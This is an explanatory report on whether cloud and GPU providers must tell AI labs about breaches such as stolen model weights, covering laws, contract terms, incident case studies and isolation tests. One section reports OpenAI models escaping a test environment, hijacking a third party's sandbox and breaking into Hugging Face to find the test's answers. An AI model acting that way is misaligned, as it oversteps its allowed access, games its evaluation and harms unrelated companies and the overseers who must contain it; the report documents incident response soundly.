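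The government is also close to finishing rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified federal information. Contractors will have to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). These rules would matter to a lab mainly when it is a federal contractor, since they concern the government's information.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but CISA has not issued the final rule needed to put it into effect. The act will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed Congress's deadline for the rule. It has since sent the final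 version to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule was still waiting for review on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period will also start only when the company reasonably believes that the incident has occurred. The law doesn't require companies to tell their customers anything.

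The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. After discovering an incident, a company must decide without unreasonable delay whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to file a public report on the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing if it would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

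A customer might learn of a breach from such a filing, but the provider judges whether the breach is material to its own investors. The theft of one customer's weights could ruin that customer while hardly affecting the finances of Amazon or Microsoft. The filing also doesn't have to say which customers were affected. A lab that is a listed company may itself have to disclose the theft of its weights from rented machines once it learns of the theft, because the SEC's rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns.

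### What the standard contracts promise

The contract may require notice where no law does. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all promise in their published data processing terms to report breaches to customers, but they define the data covered differently.

In its addendum, Amazon promises to notify customers without undue delay after AWS becomes aware of a security incident, meaning a breach of AWS's security that leads to unauthorised access to customer data or its loss, alteration or disclosure. The addendum defines "customer data" as *personal* data that the customer has uploaded. In its general customer agreement, AWS promises reasonable measures to help secure all of a customer's content, but does not similarly promise to report a breach. A lab on Amazon's standard terms may therefore have no contractual right to be told that someone copied a checkpoint containing no personal data.

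Microsoft promises to notify customers "promptly and without undue delay", to investigate, and to give them detailed information about the incident. Its addendum defines customer data as all data that the customer provides through use of the online service, including files and software. A checkpoint that a lab saves in Azure storage fits that definition.

Google makes a similar promise, which covers breaches of its own security that affect customer data on systems it manages or controls. It promises that the notice will describe the incident, the customer's affected resources, the steps Google has taken and any steps it recommends to the customer. Google's cloud terms have defined customer data to include data that customers derive from what they upload. This definition helps bring model weights under the promise, because a lab trains them in the cloud from data it uploads.

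All three promises apply only once the provider becomes aware of a breach, and none sets a deadline in hours. They also cover only failures of the provider's security, not the customer's. If a thief uses a key stolen from the lab, the provider can say that its own security worked as intended. Providers usually send notices to the administrators listed on the account, so a notice may go to someone who has left the lab.

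Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave have the same GDPR duty when they process personal data for a customer, even if they rent out bare-metal machines. To find out whether the notice clause covers model weights, a customer has to check whether it applies to all its data or appears only in a GDPR addendum. The largest labs negotiate their own contracts with cloud companies, so they may have stronger rights than the standard documents suggest, but the security terms generally aren't published. Providers also revise their standard documents from time to time, and a lab's rights depend on the version in its contract.

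### AI laws that mention weights

Several newer laws mention frontier models and their weights, but they require the lab to report to a government. None requires the cloud provider to tell the lab about a breach.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

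The definition includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, but only when this "results in death or bodily injury". If a rival or foreign government steals the weights and keeps them, there may be no injuries for years, and the lab would have nothing to report under this part of the law. The other kinds of critical safety incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. Theft by people wouldn't normally count as any of these. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

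The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader trigger. It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights when the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The state later rewrote the act along California's lines and adopted the term "critical safety incident", so a theft that has not yet injured anyone may now be outside New York's law too.

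The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give large developers 72 hours to report. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty falls on the AI lab, which the Act calls the "provider", and not on the cloud company. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property.

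The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. It lists the exfiltration of model weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, and requires developers that sign it to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in one. This is the clearest duty to report the theft of weights specifically, but like those in the state laws, it applies only if the lab already knows about the theft.

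### A worked example

Suppose a provider confirms on day 0 that an intruder controlled one of its hosts in the EU and read the disk. The host held a Californian lab's checkpoint and no personal data. The provider is a listed US company, the lab has signed the EU code of practice, and the theft hasn't injured anyone.

| Source of the duty | Who tells whom | By when | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
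| NIS2, reports | Provider tells the national authorities | Day 1 and day 3, then a final report within a month | Yes |
| NIS2, customer notice | Provider tells the lab | Without undue delay | Only if the incident is likely to affect the service |
| GDPR | Provider tells the lab | Without undue delay | No, because there was no personal data |
| FedRAMP | Provider tells federal agencies | One hour | Only if the incident affects a service that agencies use |
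| SEC rule | Provider tells investors | Four business days after deciding the incident is material | Probably not |
| CIRCIA | Provider tells CISA | 72 hours | Not yet in effect |
| Microsoft's or Google's standard terms | Provider tells the lab | Promptly and without undue delay | Yes |
| Amazon's standard addendum | Provider tells the lab | Without undue delay | No, because there was no personal data |
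| EU code of practice | Lab tells the AI Office | Five days after the lab becomes aware | Once the lab knows |
| California's SB 53 | Lab tells the state | 15 days after discovery | No, because nobody was hurt |

By day 3, a European government would have received two reports of the intrusion, but whether the lab had received any would depend largely on its cloud provider. A provider with terms like Amazon's might well tell the lab anyway, because customers would be furious if they later learned it had stayed silent, but the lab could not count on that.

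Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the host had also held users' conversations, both the GDPR and Amazon's addendum would require the provider to notify the lab. If the host had been in London and the UK bill were already law, the provider would have to send its full report by day 3 and then start identifying affected UK customers. If the provider had known on day 0 that the intruder controlled the host but had no evidence that anyone had read the disk, it could argue that its contractual duty had not yet begun.

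The lab's own report to the AI Office is due five days after it finds out about the breach, so if the provider tells it on day 20, the report is due on day 25. If nobody tells the lab and its own monitoring finds nothing, the five-day period never starts.

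## How have providers told customers in practice?

Most deadlines for notifying customers start when the provider becomes aware of a breach. In several well-documented cases, a customer or the attackers revealed the breach before the provider confirmed it. This happened twice to Okta, an identity provider that handles logins for thousands of companies. Oracle publicly denied a breach of its cloud, then told customers privately about data stolen from older servers. Fireworks AI notified customers faster, but had to expand its account of the breach a month later.

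| Case | Intrusion began | First sign, and who saw it | First notice to customers | How the stated scope changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okta, 2022 | January 16, at a support contractor | January 20; Okta | March 22, after the attackers posted screenshots | Up to 366 customers, then two |
| Okta, 2023 | September 28 | September 29; 1Password, a customer | October 19 | Files from 134 customers, then also the names and email addresses of nearly all support users |
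| Oracle, 2025 | January, by one security firm's account | Late February; Oracle, by the same account | By April 2, in private | No breach of Oracle Cloud, then usernames from two "obsolete servers" |
| Fireworks, first intrusion, 2026 | Not published | October 6; Fireworks | October 9 | Customers' stored secrets, then also billing data, datasets and incomplete weights |
| Fireworks, second intrusion, 2026 | October 23 at its cloud provider, October 24 at Fireworks | October 24; Fireworks | November 9 in public; at least one customer may have heard on November 2 | No separate figures |

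Okta took 61 days from the first sign to the first notice in its 2022 incident, and 20 days in its 2023 incident. Fireworks took three days in its first incident and up to 16 in its second. During those days, most customers had no reason to check their own systems. These figures don't show that anyone missed a deadline, because a first sign isn't the same as awareness in the legal sense.

### Okta in 2022: screenshots from the attackers

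Okta used a contractor, Sitel, to handle some of its customer support. According to a timeline Okta later published, its security team received an alert on January 20, 2022, after someone tried to add a new password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from an unfamiliar location. Okta suspended the account and passed the details to Sitel, which hired a forensic firm. The firm finished its report on March 10, and Okta received a summary a week later. Okta told its customers nothing in the meantime, because it regarded the episode as a failed attempt to take over one account.

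On March 22, an extortion group called Lapsus$ posted screenshots from the engineer's computer. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, responded that the Okta service "has not been breached". Later that day the company said the intruder might have reached the data of up to 366 customers, about 2.5 percent of the total. To get this figure, it counted every customer whose account Sitel's staff had opened between January 16 and 21. In April, Okta reported that the intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 minutes and looked at two customers' accounts.

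One screenshot showed the account of an employee at Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. Cloudflare started investigating within minutes of seeing the screenshot, without waiting for Okta. Cloudflare said it had been copying its Okta logs to a separate system every five minutes, so it could search further back than the 90 days Okta provided. It found 144 employees who had reset a password or changed a second factor since the start of December, and made them all choose new passwords.

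Judging by the final count, Okta's guess in January was nearly right. But Okta had no good evidence for it at the time, and later acknowledged that it had "made a mistake". If the intruder had opened 200 accounts instead of two, those customers would have heard nothing for the same two months.

### Okta in 2023: customers who noticed first

The second breach began in Okta's customer support system. When a customer reports a problem, support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between the customer's browser and a website. The file can contain a session token, which lets anyone who has it continue the user's session without a password. From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder used a stolen service account, a login intended for software, to read files customers had uploaded.

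On September 29, an employee of 1Password, which makes a password manager, received an email about a list of administrators they hadn't requested. 1Password reported this to Okta. On October 2, an administrator at the security firm BeyondTrust uploaded a HAR file to Okta. Within 30 minutes, someone used the token in it to try to get into BeyondTrust's Okta account. BeyondTrust blocked the attempt, told Okta the same day, and asked Okta's support staff to pass the case to their security team. Okta confirmed the breach to BeyondTrust on October 19.

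Okta later explained why its investigators had missed the intruder for two weeks. The support system created one kind of log entry when someone opened a file from a support case and another when someone opened it from a general list. The investigators searched for the first kind, but the intruder had opened files from the list. On October 13, BeyondTrust, an Okta customer, gave Okta a suspicious IP address, and searching the logs for that address led the investigators to the entries they had missed.

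On October 18, Cloudflare detected an attack that used a stolen token, and it also contacted Okta before Okta notified it. All three customers are unusually good at security. Another company might have overlooked an unexpected email or assumed that one of its own administrators had made a mistake.

On November 3, Okta said that the intruder had obtained files from 134 customers and hijacked the sessions of five. At the end of the month it added that the intruder had also downloaded a report listing nearly everyone who used the support system. For nearly all of them the report held only a name and an email address, so the main danger was phishing. Okta's investigators had recreated this report earlier, but with a filter that the intruder hadn't applied, and they realised their mistake when they noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs.

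### Oracle in 2025: a denial, then private notices

On March 20, 2025, a seller on a criminal forum offered six million records from Oracle's cloud login systems, including encrypted passwords and key files. The seller said the data concerned more than 140,000 customers. Oracle told reporters, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." It added that the published credentials weren't for Oracle Cloud and that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost data.

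Other evidence soon contradicted the simplest reading of that statement. The seller had placed a text file containing an email address on one of Oracle's login servers, and a public web archive had kept a copy, which suggested that the seller could write to the server. The security firm CloudSEK found that the server had been running old Oracle software with a known flaw. Several companies told the news site BleepingComputer that sample records contained their employees' real names and email addresses. The evidence pointed to an intrusion but didn't establish that the seller had all six million records or could decrypt the passwords.

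The security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that Oracle was relying on a product name to deny the breach. Oracle had renamed its older service "Oracle Cloud Classic", so it could truthfully say that "Oracle Cloud" had not been breached, even though Classic, which it also ran, had been. On April 2, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had begun telling some customers about stolen login details. Beaumont said customers were getting this news only by word of mouth. The security firm CyberAngel, citing an unnamed source, said the intruder had been in the system since January and Oracle had noticed in late February.

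Oracle then wrote to customers that its current service, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), "has NOT experienced a security breach". In the same letter, it said that a hacker had taken usernames from "two obsolete servers that were never a part of OCI", and that the passwords on them were unusable because they were encrypted or hashed. Even if both statements are accurate, customers who had moved from the old service to the new one and kept the same accounts and passwords needed to know about the old servers, and Oracle's public denial gave them no reason to investigate.

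On April 16, nearly four weeks after the seller's post, CISA (2025) still called the compromise "potential", but it gave Oracle's customers advice they could follow without knowing whose version of events was right. It told them to look for unusual logins, particularly by administrators and service accounts, and to check whether API keys or shared accounts were linked to any affected identity. It also advised users to change any affected password they had reused elsewhere.

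### Fireworks in 2026: notices passed down a chain

Fireworks published its first bulletin three days after discovering the first intrusion. The intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored API keys and other secrets, according to David. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and published what it had found by November 9. By then the list of exposed data had grown to include invoices, account balances and the names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources, according to 杨. Fireworks warned that it might still find more. It hasn't said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials.

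The November update acknowledged that the intruder reached some customers' incomplete model files. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links this finding to the investigation of the first intrusion, although 杨's summary gives a single list of data for both intrusions. It is less clear whether the intruder copied the files out. A heading in 杨's summary describes the unfinished weights as leaked, but the text lists them as accessed. A customer whose weights were on the list should assume that the intruder has a copy.

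Nobody has said publicly whose weights they were. Uber, Notion (a software company) and Cursor (which makes an AI coding tool) each traced incidents of their own to Fireworks, and none has reported losing weights. An unnamed source in the Claims Journal article said the second intrusion, through the other cloud provider, involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

The three customers learned of their losses in different ways. After Fireworks notified Uber, an investigation established on October 13 that the intruder had used the credentials to access Uber's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). The theft affected 149,346 people, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026). Because the data was in Uber's own storage account, it was probably easier to establish what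 the intruder had read.

Notion's data was in Fireworks' own systems, so Notion had to rely on what Fireworks told it. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On November 2, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion examined it and found only artificial test data.
- On November 3, Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and the next day it deleted everything it had stored there.
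- On November 6, Fireworks reported that intruders might have accessed customers' data as well.
- On November 8, Fireworks confirmed the final set of affected data, which turned out to include transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion's AI.
- On November 9, Notion contacted the affected customers, who made up less than one percent of its workspaces.

If Notion had stopped investigating on November 2, it would have concluded that its customers were unaffected. Deleting the data reduced the risk of further theft, but it could have removed Notion's only means of checking Fireworks' findings. Before deleting its data, a lab in the same position should save a list of its files with their sizes and hashes, so it can later compare the list with what the provider says the intruder took.

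OpenAI depended on a supplier in the same way after a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9, 2025, and told OpenAI it was investigating, but didn't hand over the affected data until November 25. OpenAI could then work out which of its users to notify. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

Cursor says its own monitoring found the intruder. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the intruder used a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions from a storage bucket. A few of those records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used them to get into other services Cursor relied on, where it found archived source code, customer support data and more credentials. On October 29, it used one of those credentials to put a malicious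 copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the servers that supply extensions to Cursor's users.

An earlier warning might have stopped this chain at the first step, because Cursor could have cancelled the key. But Cursor hasn't said when the intruder copied the bucket. If that happened before October 6, when Fireworks noticed its own breach, even an immediate warning would have come too late to protect the bucket, though Cursor might still have had time to replace the credentials inside it.

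### What notices leave out

A notified customer needs to know when the intruder had access, which files the intruder opened, and what evidence supports both. Notices often omit some of this. Notion, for instance, advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into its AI "during the timeframe of the incident", but its public advisory gives no dates. It did let those customers retrieve the affected transcripts and search them for passwords, which is more useful than a general description.

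The time window matters most when the intruder used valid credentials. Suppose a lab's inference servers read a checkpoint 100 times a day, and the provider reports that an intruder used one of the lab's keys sometime in the past 30 days. The lab has to explain 3,000 log entries, most or all of which are its own. If the provider narrows the window to one hour, the lab has about four entries to explain. The intruder's IP address can also narrow the search, as it did when BeyondTrust gave one to Okta.

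Cursor published its *Security notice* on the day it found the malicious extension, and the notice is unusually complete. It gives the period of exposure (2:27am to 1:35pm Pacific time), hashes of the malicious files, the address of the intruder's server, a command to check for infection, and scripts to remove it. At first it named only version 2.1.313 of the extension, and Cursor added version 2.1.312 two weeks later. The command searched for a login key that the malicious program had left behind, so it may have caught both versions.

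Cursor had a particular reason to publish these details, because the malicious program ran on users' own computers and only the users could find and remove it. When an intruder has been in the provider's systems, the provider can clean them up itself and has less need to tell customers how to do it.

Providers share raw logs with customers less often than technical details. In 2022, Okta promised each of the 366 customers a report of everything Sitel's staff had done in that customer's account during the five days in question. A customer could check the report against its own records for actions that nobody had requested. In 2023, Microsoft gave the Commerce Department only parts of the logs it asked for. Other customers' privacy is less of an obstacle to sharing logs when the entries refer to a single customer's account, as in Okta's case.

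Providers also update their notices after publishing them. The web hosting company Vercel (2026) kept a single page for its April 2026 breach, with sections for updates, affected customers, known facts, recommendations and signs of compromise. It declared the incident closed on October 16. Notion also revised its advisory, and linked to the earlier version so readers could see what had changed. A customer can't tell from a revised page alone whether an earlier assurance was removed, so it's sensible to save a dated copy of each notice.

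The most useful thing a customer can usually do after a notice is replace every credential the intruder might have seen, but this is difficult to do completely. After Okta's second breach in 2023, Cloudflare replaced most of its exposed credentials but missed one access token and three service accounts because it wrongly believed they were no longer in use. An intruder used them to get into Cloudflare's internal systems that November. A lab told that someone has copied a checkpoint can't make the copied weights useless in the same way, but it can protect its other checkpoints, save its logs before they expire, and start looking for the copy.

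### Why providers wait

Providers usually delay telling customers because they are still uncertain about what happened. Okta said that it didn't know in January 2022 how far the intrusion at Sitel had gone, and that it would have acted differently with the facts it had by late March. Early notices can also mislead, as Fireworks' first message to Notion did. But a provider can tell customers what it doesn't yet know. Hugging Face published its notice the same week it detected an intruder, while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

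Contracts can delay a notice when several companies are involved. Sitel had commissioned the forensic report in 2022, so Okta had to wait for Sitel to pass it on. Bradbury publicly criticised the delay, though Okta could have warned its customers without the report. Companies also restrict forensic reports because customers may use them in lawsuits. In 2020, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give its forensic firm's report to customers who were suing it. A provider that fears a similar order may send customers a short summary written by its lawyers.

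Police or prosecutors sometimes ask companies to delay disclosure. The telecommunications company AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts from an account it rented from Snowflake, a cloud data company. The US Justice Department approved delays in public disclosure in May and June on grounds of national security and public safety. AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12, twelve weeks after learning of it. Such approvals are rare, and these concerned a public filing. A private message to one affected lab would be less likely to alert the thieves, though a provider's lawyers might not want to rely on that distinction.

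Providers also worry that telling customers will help the attacker. An intruder who learns of an investigation may erase evidence or move faster, and a public description of an unrepaired flaw may attract other attackers. Okta cut off the 2023 intruder on October 17 and notified customers two days later. That order makes sense once a provider knows how the intruder is getting in, but the case for waiting is much weaker when the provider hasn't found the intruder at all. For two weeks Okta couldn't shut the intruder out, and customers kept uploading HAR files to the support system. Asking customers to remove session tokens from those files would have protected them and revealed very little to the intruder.

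## How much can customers of specialist GPU clouds see?

A customer that gets a late or vague notice has to rely on its own records, and a GPU cloud supplies different records from AWS, Azure or Google Cloud. Some GPU clouds share evidence about the hardware that customers of the large providers normally can't get. But logs of who read a file can be harder to turn on at GPU clouds. In 2026, outside testers also found that several GPU clouds had failed to isolate customers from one another.

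### Who runs the cluster

GPU clouds often rent out clusters, which are groups of machines joined by a fast private network. Many clusters run Kubernetes, open-source software that decides which machine runs each program. Each program runs in a container, which packages it with the files it needs. Containers on the same machine share its operating system, so a container is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine.

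In NVIDIA's reference design for companies that rent out its chips, the operator controls everything from the building's physical security up to the host operating system and the software that schedules work, while the tenant manages the applications in its containers. CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, divides the work similarly. It runs Kubernetes, the operating system and the hardware drivers. Customers decide who may use their account, set network rules and protect their own data.

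The provider maintains the operating system on a managed cluster, unlike on a rented virtual machine, but the customer may still be able to monitor it. CoreWeave lets customers install security programs that monitor what their containers do, and many GPU clouds give customers administrator rights on machines they don't share with other customers.

### What CoreWeave and Nebius show their customers

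CoreWeave offers several kinds of record, each with its own conditions.

| Record | How the customer gets it | How long CoreWeave keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the account and its clusters | Through CoreWeave's monitoring service, or forwarded to the customer's own systems | 3 months |
| Reads of stored files | Customer asks support to enable the log, then switches it on | Customer decides |
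| Other platform and application logs | Through the monitoring service; support must arrange forwarding of platform logs | 7 days |
| Measurements from hardware and networks | The same | 3 months |
| CoreWeave staff's requests for access | Forwarded, if the customer has enabled the feature | No commitment |

An AWS customer can switch on data events without asking anyone. At CoreWeave, the storage log was still in "limited availability" in October 2026. The customer has to contact support, wait for CoreWeave to create a storage bucket for the log, grant it permission to write there, report back, and then choose which events to record. According to CoreWeave, turning on read logging for the whole organisation covers only buckets created afterwards. A lab with checkpoints in an older bucket would have no log of reads from it until it switched on logging for that bucket too.

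CoreWeave writes these entries in batches at least every 15 minutes, so a thief with a fast connection could copy several checkpoints before the first entry appeared.

The seven-day limit in CoreWeave's *Service levels and limits* matters most when customers are notified of a breach late. Okta took 20 days to notify customers of its 2023 breach. After a similar delay, a CoreWeave customer would have lost its programs' logs from the day of the first sign, unless it had copied them elsewhere. CoreWeave's *Introduction to Telemetry Relay* describes a service for doing this. By default it forwards only audit logs. Since June 2026, customers have been able to set up this forwarding themselves once CoreWeave has enabled the option for them. They have to ask support whether and when platform logs can be forwarded.

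Those platform records can be worth the effort. In March 2026, CoreWeave's list of data it could forward included operating system and network logs, as well as measurements from the network cards and each server's management processor. If the provider restarts a server through that processor, the customer's operating system will show that the machine restarted but not who ordered it. The measurements probably wouldn't show who ordered it either, because they mostly describe the hardware's health and load. A count of the bytes that passed through a network port doesn't show where they went.

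CoreWeave also gives customers some control over its employees' access. Staff have no standing access to customers' systems, and a customer that turns on the approval feature can approve or deny each request. Approved access ends after eight hours, and unanswered requests expire after two. An intruder using the normal tools with an employee's stolen login would therefore need the customer's permission, and a request at 3am might alert the customer. The customer would see no request if the intruder bypassed those tools. The customer also needs to have set up log forwarding beforehand, because CoreWeave does not commit to keeping these logs so that it can supply them later.

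Nebius, a European GPU cloud, makes the first step easier by collecting audit logs automatically from the time a customer opens an account. Only the customer's administrators can view them. According to Nebius's *Audit Logs*, the service was available in all its regions but still "in preview". Exported logs include only control-plane events unless the customer asks for data events, so an investigator who used the default export could have no record of who read stored files. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, can collect several other kinds of log from Nebius, including Kubernetes logs and the text that a machine prints to its console. Datadog's list of these logs doesn't include records of individual network connections, so a lab may have to log those on its own machines.

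### SemiAnalysis' tests of 32 clusters

Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds, tested 32 clusters supplied by 25 providers (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, 2026). The testers checked whether the installed software was recent enough to include fixes for known flaws, and then whether a customer could reach anyone else's systems. They used only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, with help from publicly available AI models. When they found a way to run programs on another customer's machines, they demonstrated it on a second account of their own.

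On some clusters, the testers could see details of other customers, such as the names of their machines. On some shared servers, they broke out of their own container or virtual machine and gained administrator rights. They could also read other customers' data, including traffic to AI models that a customer was serving to the public. The exposed information belonged to banks, telecommunications companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies.

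SemiAnalysis has not published how often isolation failed across the 32 clusters or named the providers in the worst cases, so readers can't check the "most" in the title. The faults range from an outdated driver to control of a stranger's machines. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this industry and promotes its own ratings, which gives it a reason to publish striking cases. But it reproduced the most serious fault for the affected provider, which eventually fixed it.

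One of the clearest failures involved a monitoring dashboard, the tool a customer would use to look for an intruder. The testers' dashboard showed them somebody else's machine. After reporting this, they found that the dashboard's access key could retrieve every customer's logs and measurements, which were kept separate only in the display. The data included how busy each GPU was, how much space each directory used, and how many requests an AI model was receiving. This information could help a thief find the model weights, though it does not include the weights themselves.

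Nanos and colleagues don't mention any provider or customer who noticed the tests before SemiAnalysis reported them. The providers had agreed to be tested, so they may have ignored activity they would normally have worried about. The other customers hadn't agreed to the tests, but they had little chance of noticing them, because a request to the provider's monitoring system doesn't touch customers' machines and would have left no trace in their logs.

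SemiAnalysis told the providers what it had found, and when some responded slowly or with hostility, it went to their customers and investors. It is not public whether the providers then told the customers whose information had been exposed. One provider fixed the fault that affected the intelligence agency within a week. Another, where the testers had shown that they could run programs on a second customer's machines, needed several reminders. Its customers shared machines and part of the control software. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) blames this setup on the provider, which had ignored vCluster's recommendations for its software. vCluster has an obvious interest in that explanation, but SemiAnalysis had reached the same conclusion.

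Other faults were in hardware that tenants can't normally inspect. Some providers had left the network for servers' management processors open to tenants. On at least one host, a tenant could reach the small computer inside the network card that is supposed to keep customers separate. Wiping the server's disks doesn't reset that computer, so one customer's tampering could outlast its rental and affect the next customer.

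### Dedicated machines and better results

The largest AI companies avoid many of these faults by renting bare-metal clusters. According to Nanos and colleagues, these companies generally give the operator at most read access to their systems. Customers that share machines, often because they need only a few GPUs, are the most exposed. But SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* points out that even a customer that rents a whole data centre needs isolation, presumably because the provider's own systems remain connected to the data centre.

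Some providers did well. SemiAnalysis gave CoreWeave its highest rating, Platinum, in its previous round of tests, although that rating covers performance and reliability as well as security. In one comparison from the 2026 tests, Azure passed all four checks for up-to-date software, while an unnamed provider with a low rating failed all four, although Azure's GPU driver was out of date in another environment. The only specialist provider SemiAnalysis knew of that pays outsiders who report security flaws was Together, a GPU cloud that also serves AI models.

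At several providers, virtual machines also limited the damage. Testers who escaped from a container there were still inside a virtual machine, with no direct access to the host. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests don't show how well it would have contained them.

Customers can also ask for audit reports. CoreWeave has a SOC 2 Type II report for its bare-metal machines and its Kubernetes service, which means an outside auditor examined whether its security controls worked over a period of time. That is better evidence than a provider's own description of its controls. But auditors test a defined set of controls, often by sampling, and may not try, as SemiAnalysis did, to reach another customer's data.

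### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and Modal

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, the models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They took over a sandbox, a space for running untrusted code, that a Modal customer had set up. From there they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The intruder had spread through several of its clusters over a weekend, and the company detected and stopped it on Monday, July 13. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine security alerts, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

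OpenAI received the alert that led to its own discovery on July 19, six days later. It had seen earlier signs. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity by models taking the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, responders found that models had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

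Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it did this. The company's main source was the intruder's logs, which it retrieved from the outside sandbox while stopping the attack. It matched the commands in those logs with records from its own data-processing machines and API. Much of the material was encrypted, and commercial AI models refused to analyse real attack commands, so the investigators used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers.

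Much of the best evidence thus came from a rented container that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. If the intruder had erased its logs there, Hugging Face would have had to rely mainly on its own logs. Even with both sets, the figure counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover. Hugging Face's animated replay puts the first foothold on July 9, while OpenAI dates the first command its models ran on Hugging Face's servers to July 11. The dates may differ because Hugging Face counted from the intruder's arrival in the sandbox.

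Stolen credentials connected the two investigations. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's models had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Neither company had been able to establish who was responsible from its own logs alone.

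The companies then told their customers different things:

- Hugging Face's notice of July 16 advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. On July 27 it reported that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and some records of searches. It found no other customer datasets or models affected.
- OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. A week later it added that they had used four accounts on four other services, and that it would notify the services' owners directly. It has since said that the incident did not affect its own customers' data.
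- Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed on July 28 that the models had used a customer's account. He told reporters that the customer had left an interface open to the internet and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*.

OpenAI's report supports Modal's account, because the models took control of the customer's container without breaking out of it. Providers' standard promises to report breaches of their own security might therefore not have applied. Neither Modal nor OpenAI named the customer, and it is not public when the customer learned of the intrusion or what its own logs recorded.

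### When a provider rents from another provider

AI labs often depend on longer chains of suppliers than the Modal customer did. A lab might pay an inference company to serve its model, and that company may rent machines from a GPU cloud, which may itself be reselling another provider's capacity. The dashboard that SemiAnalysis examined included data about "tenants of tenants", the customers of resellers. At another provider, a well-known inference company was one of the tenants on the shared machines. Its users had no contract with the GPU cloud and might not have known which one it was.

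Each company in such a chain normally gives its logs to its direct customer. If a lab rents CoreWeave machines through a reseller, the reseller holds the CoreWeave account, so it receives the audit logs and decides whether CoreWeave's staff may have access. The lab sees these records only if the reseller passes them on. The reseller may be unable to share a complete log if it has other customers on the same account. The company that runs the hosts may not know that the lab exists.

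Notices travel the same way, and each company may want to assess the news before passing it on. With a single provider, the delay is *D* + *A* + *N*: the time to the first alert, then to assess it, then to send the notice. Each further supplier adds an *A* and an *N* of its own, so with *n* suppliers the lab learns of the breach after

*D* + (*A*₁ + *N*₁) + (*A*₂ + *N*₂) + … + (*Aₙ* + *Nₙ*).

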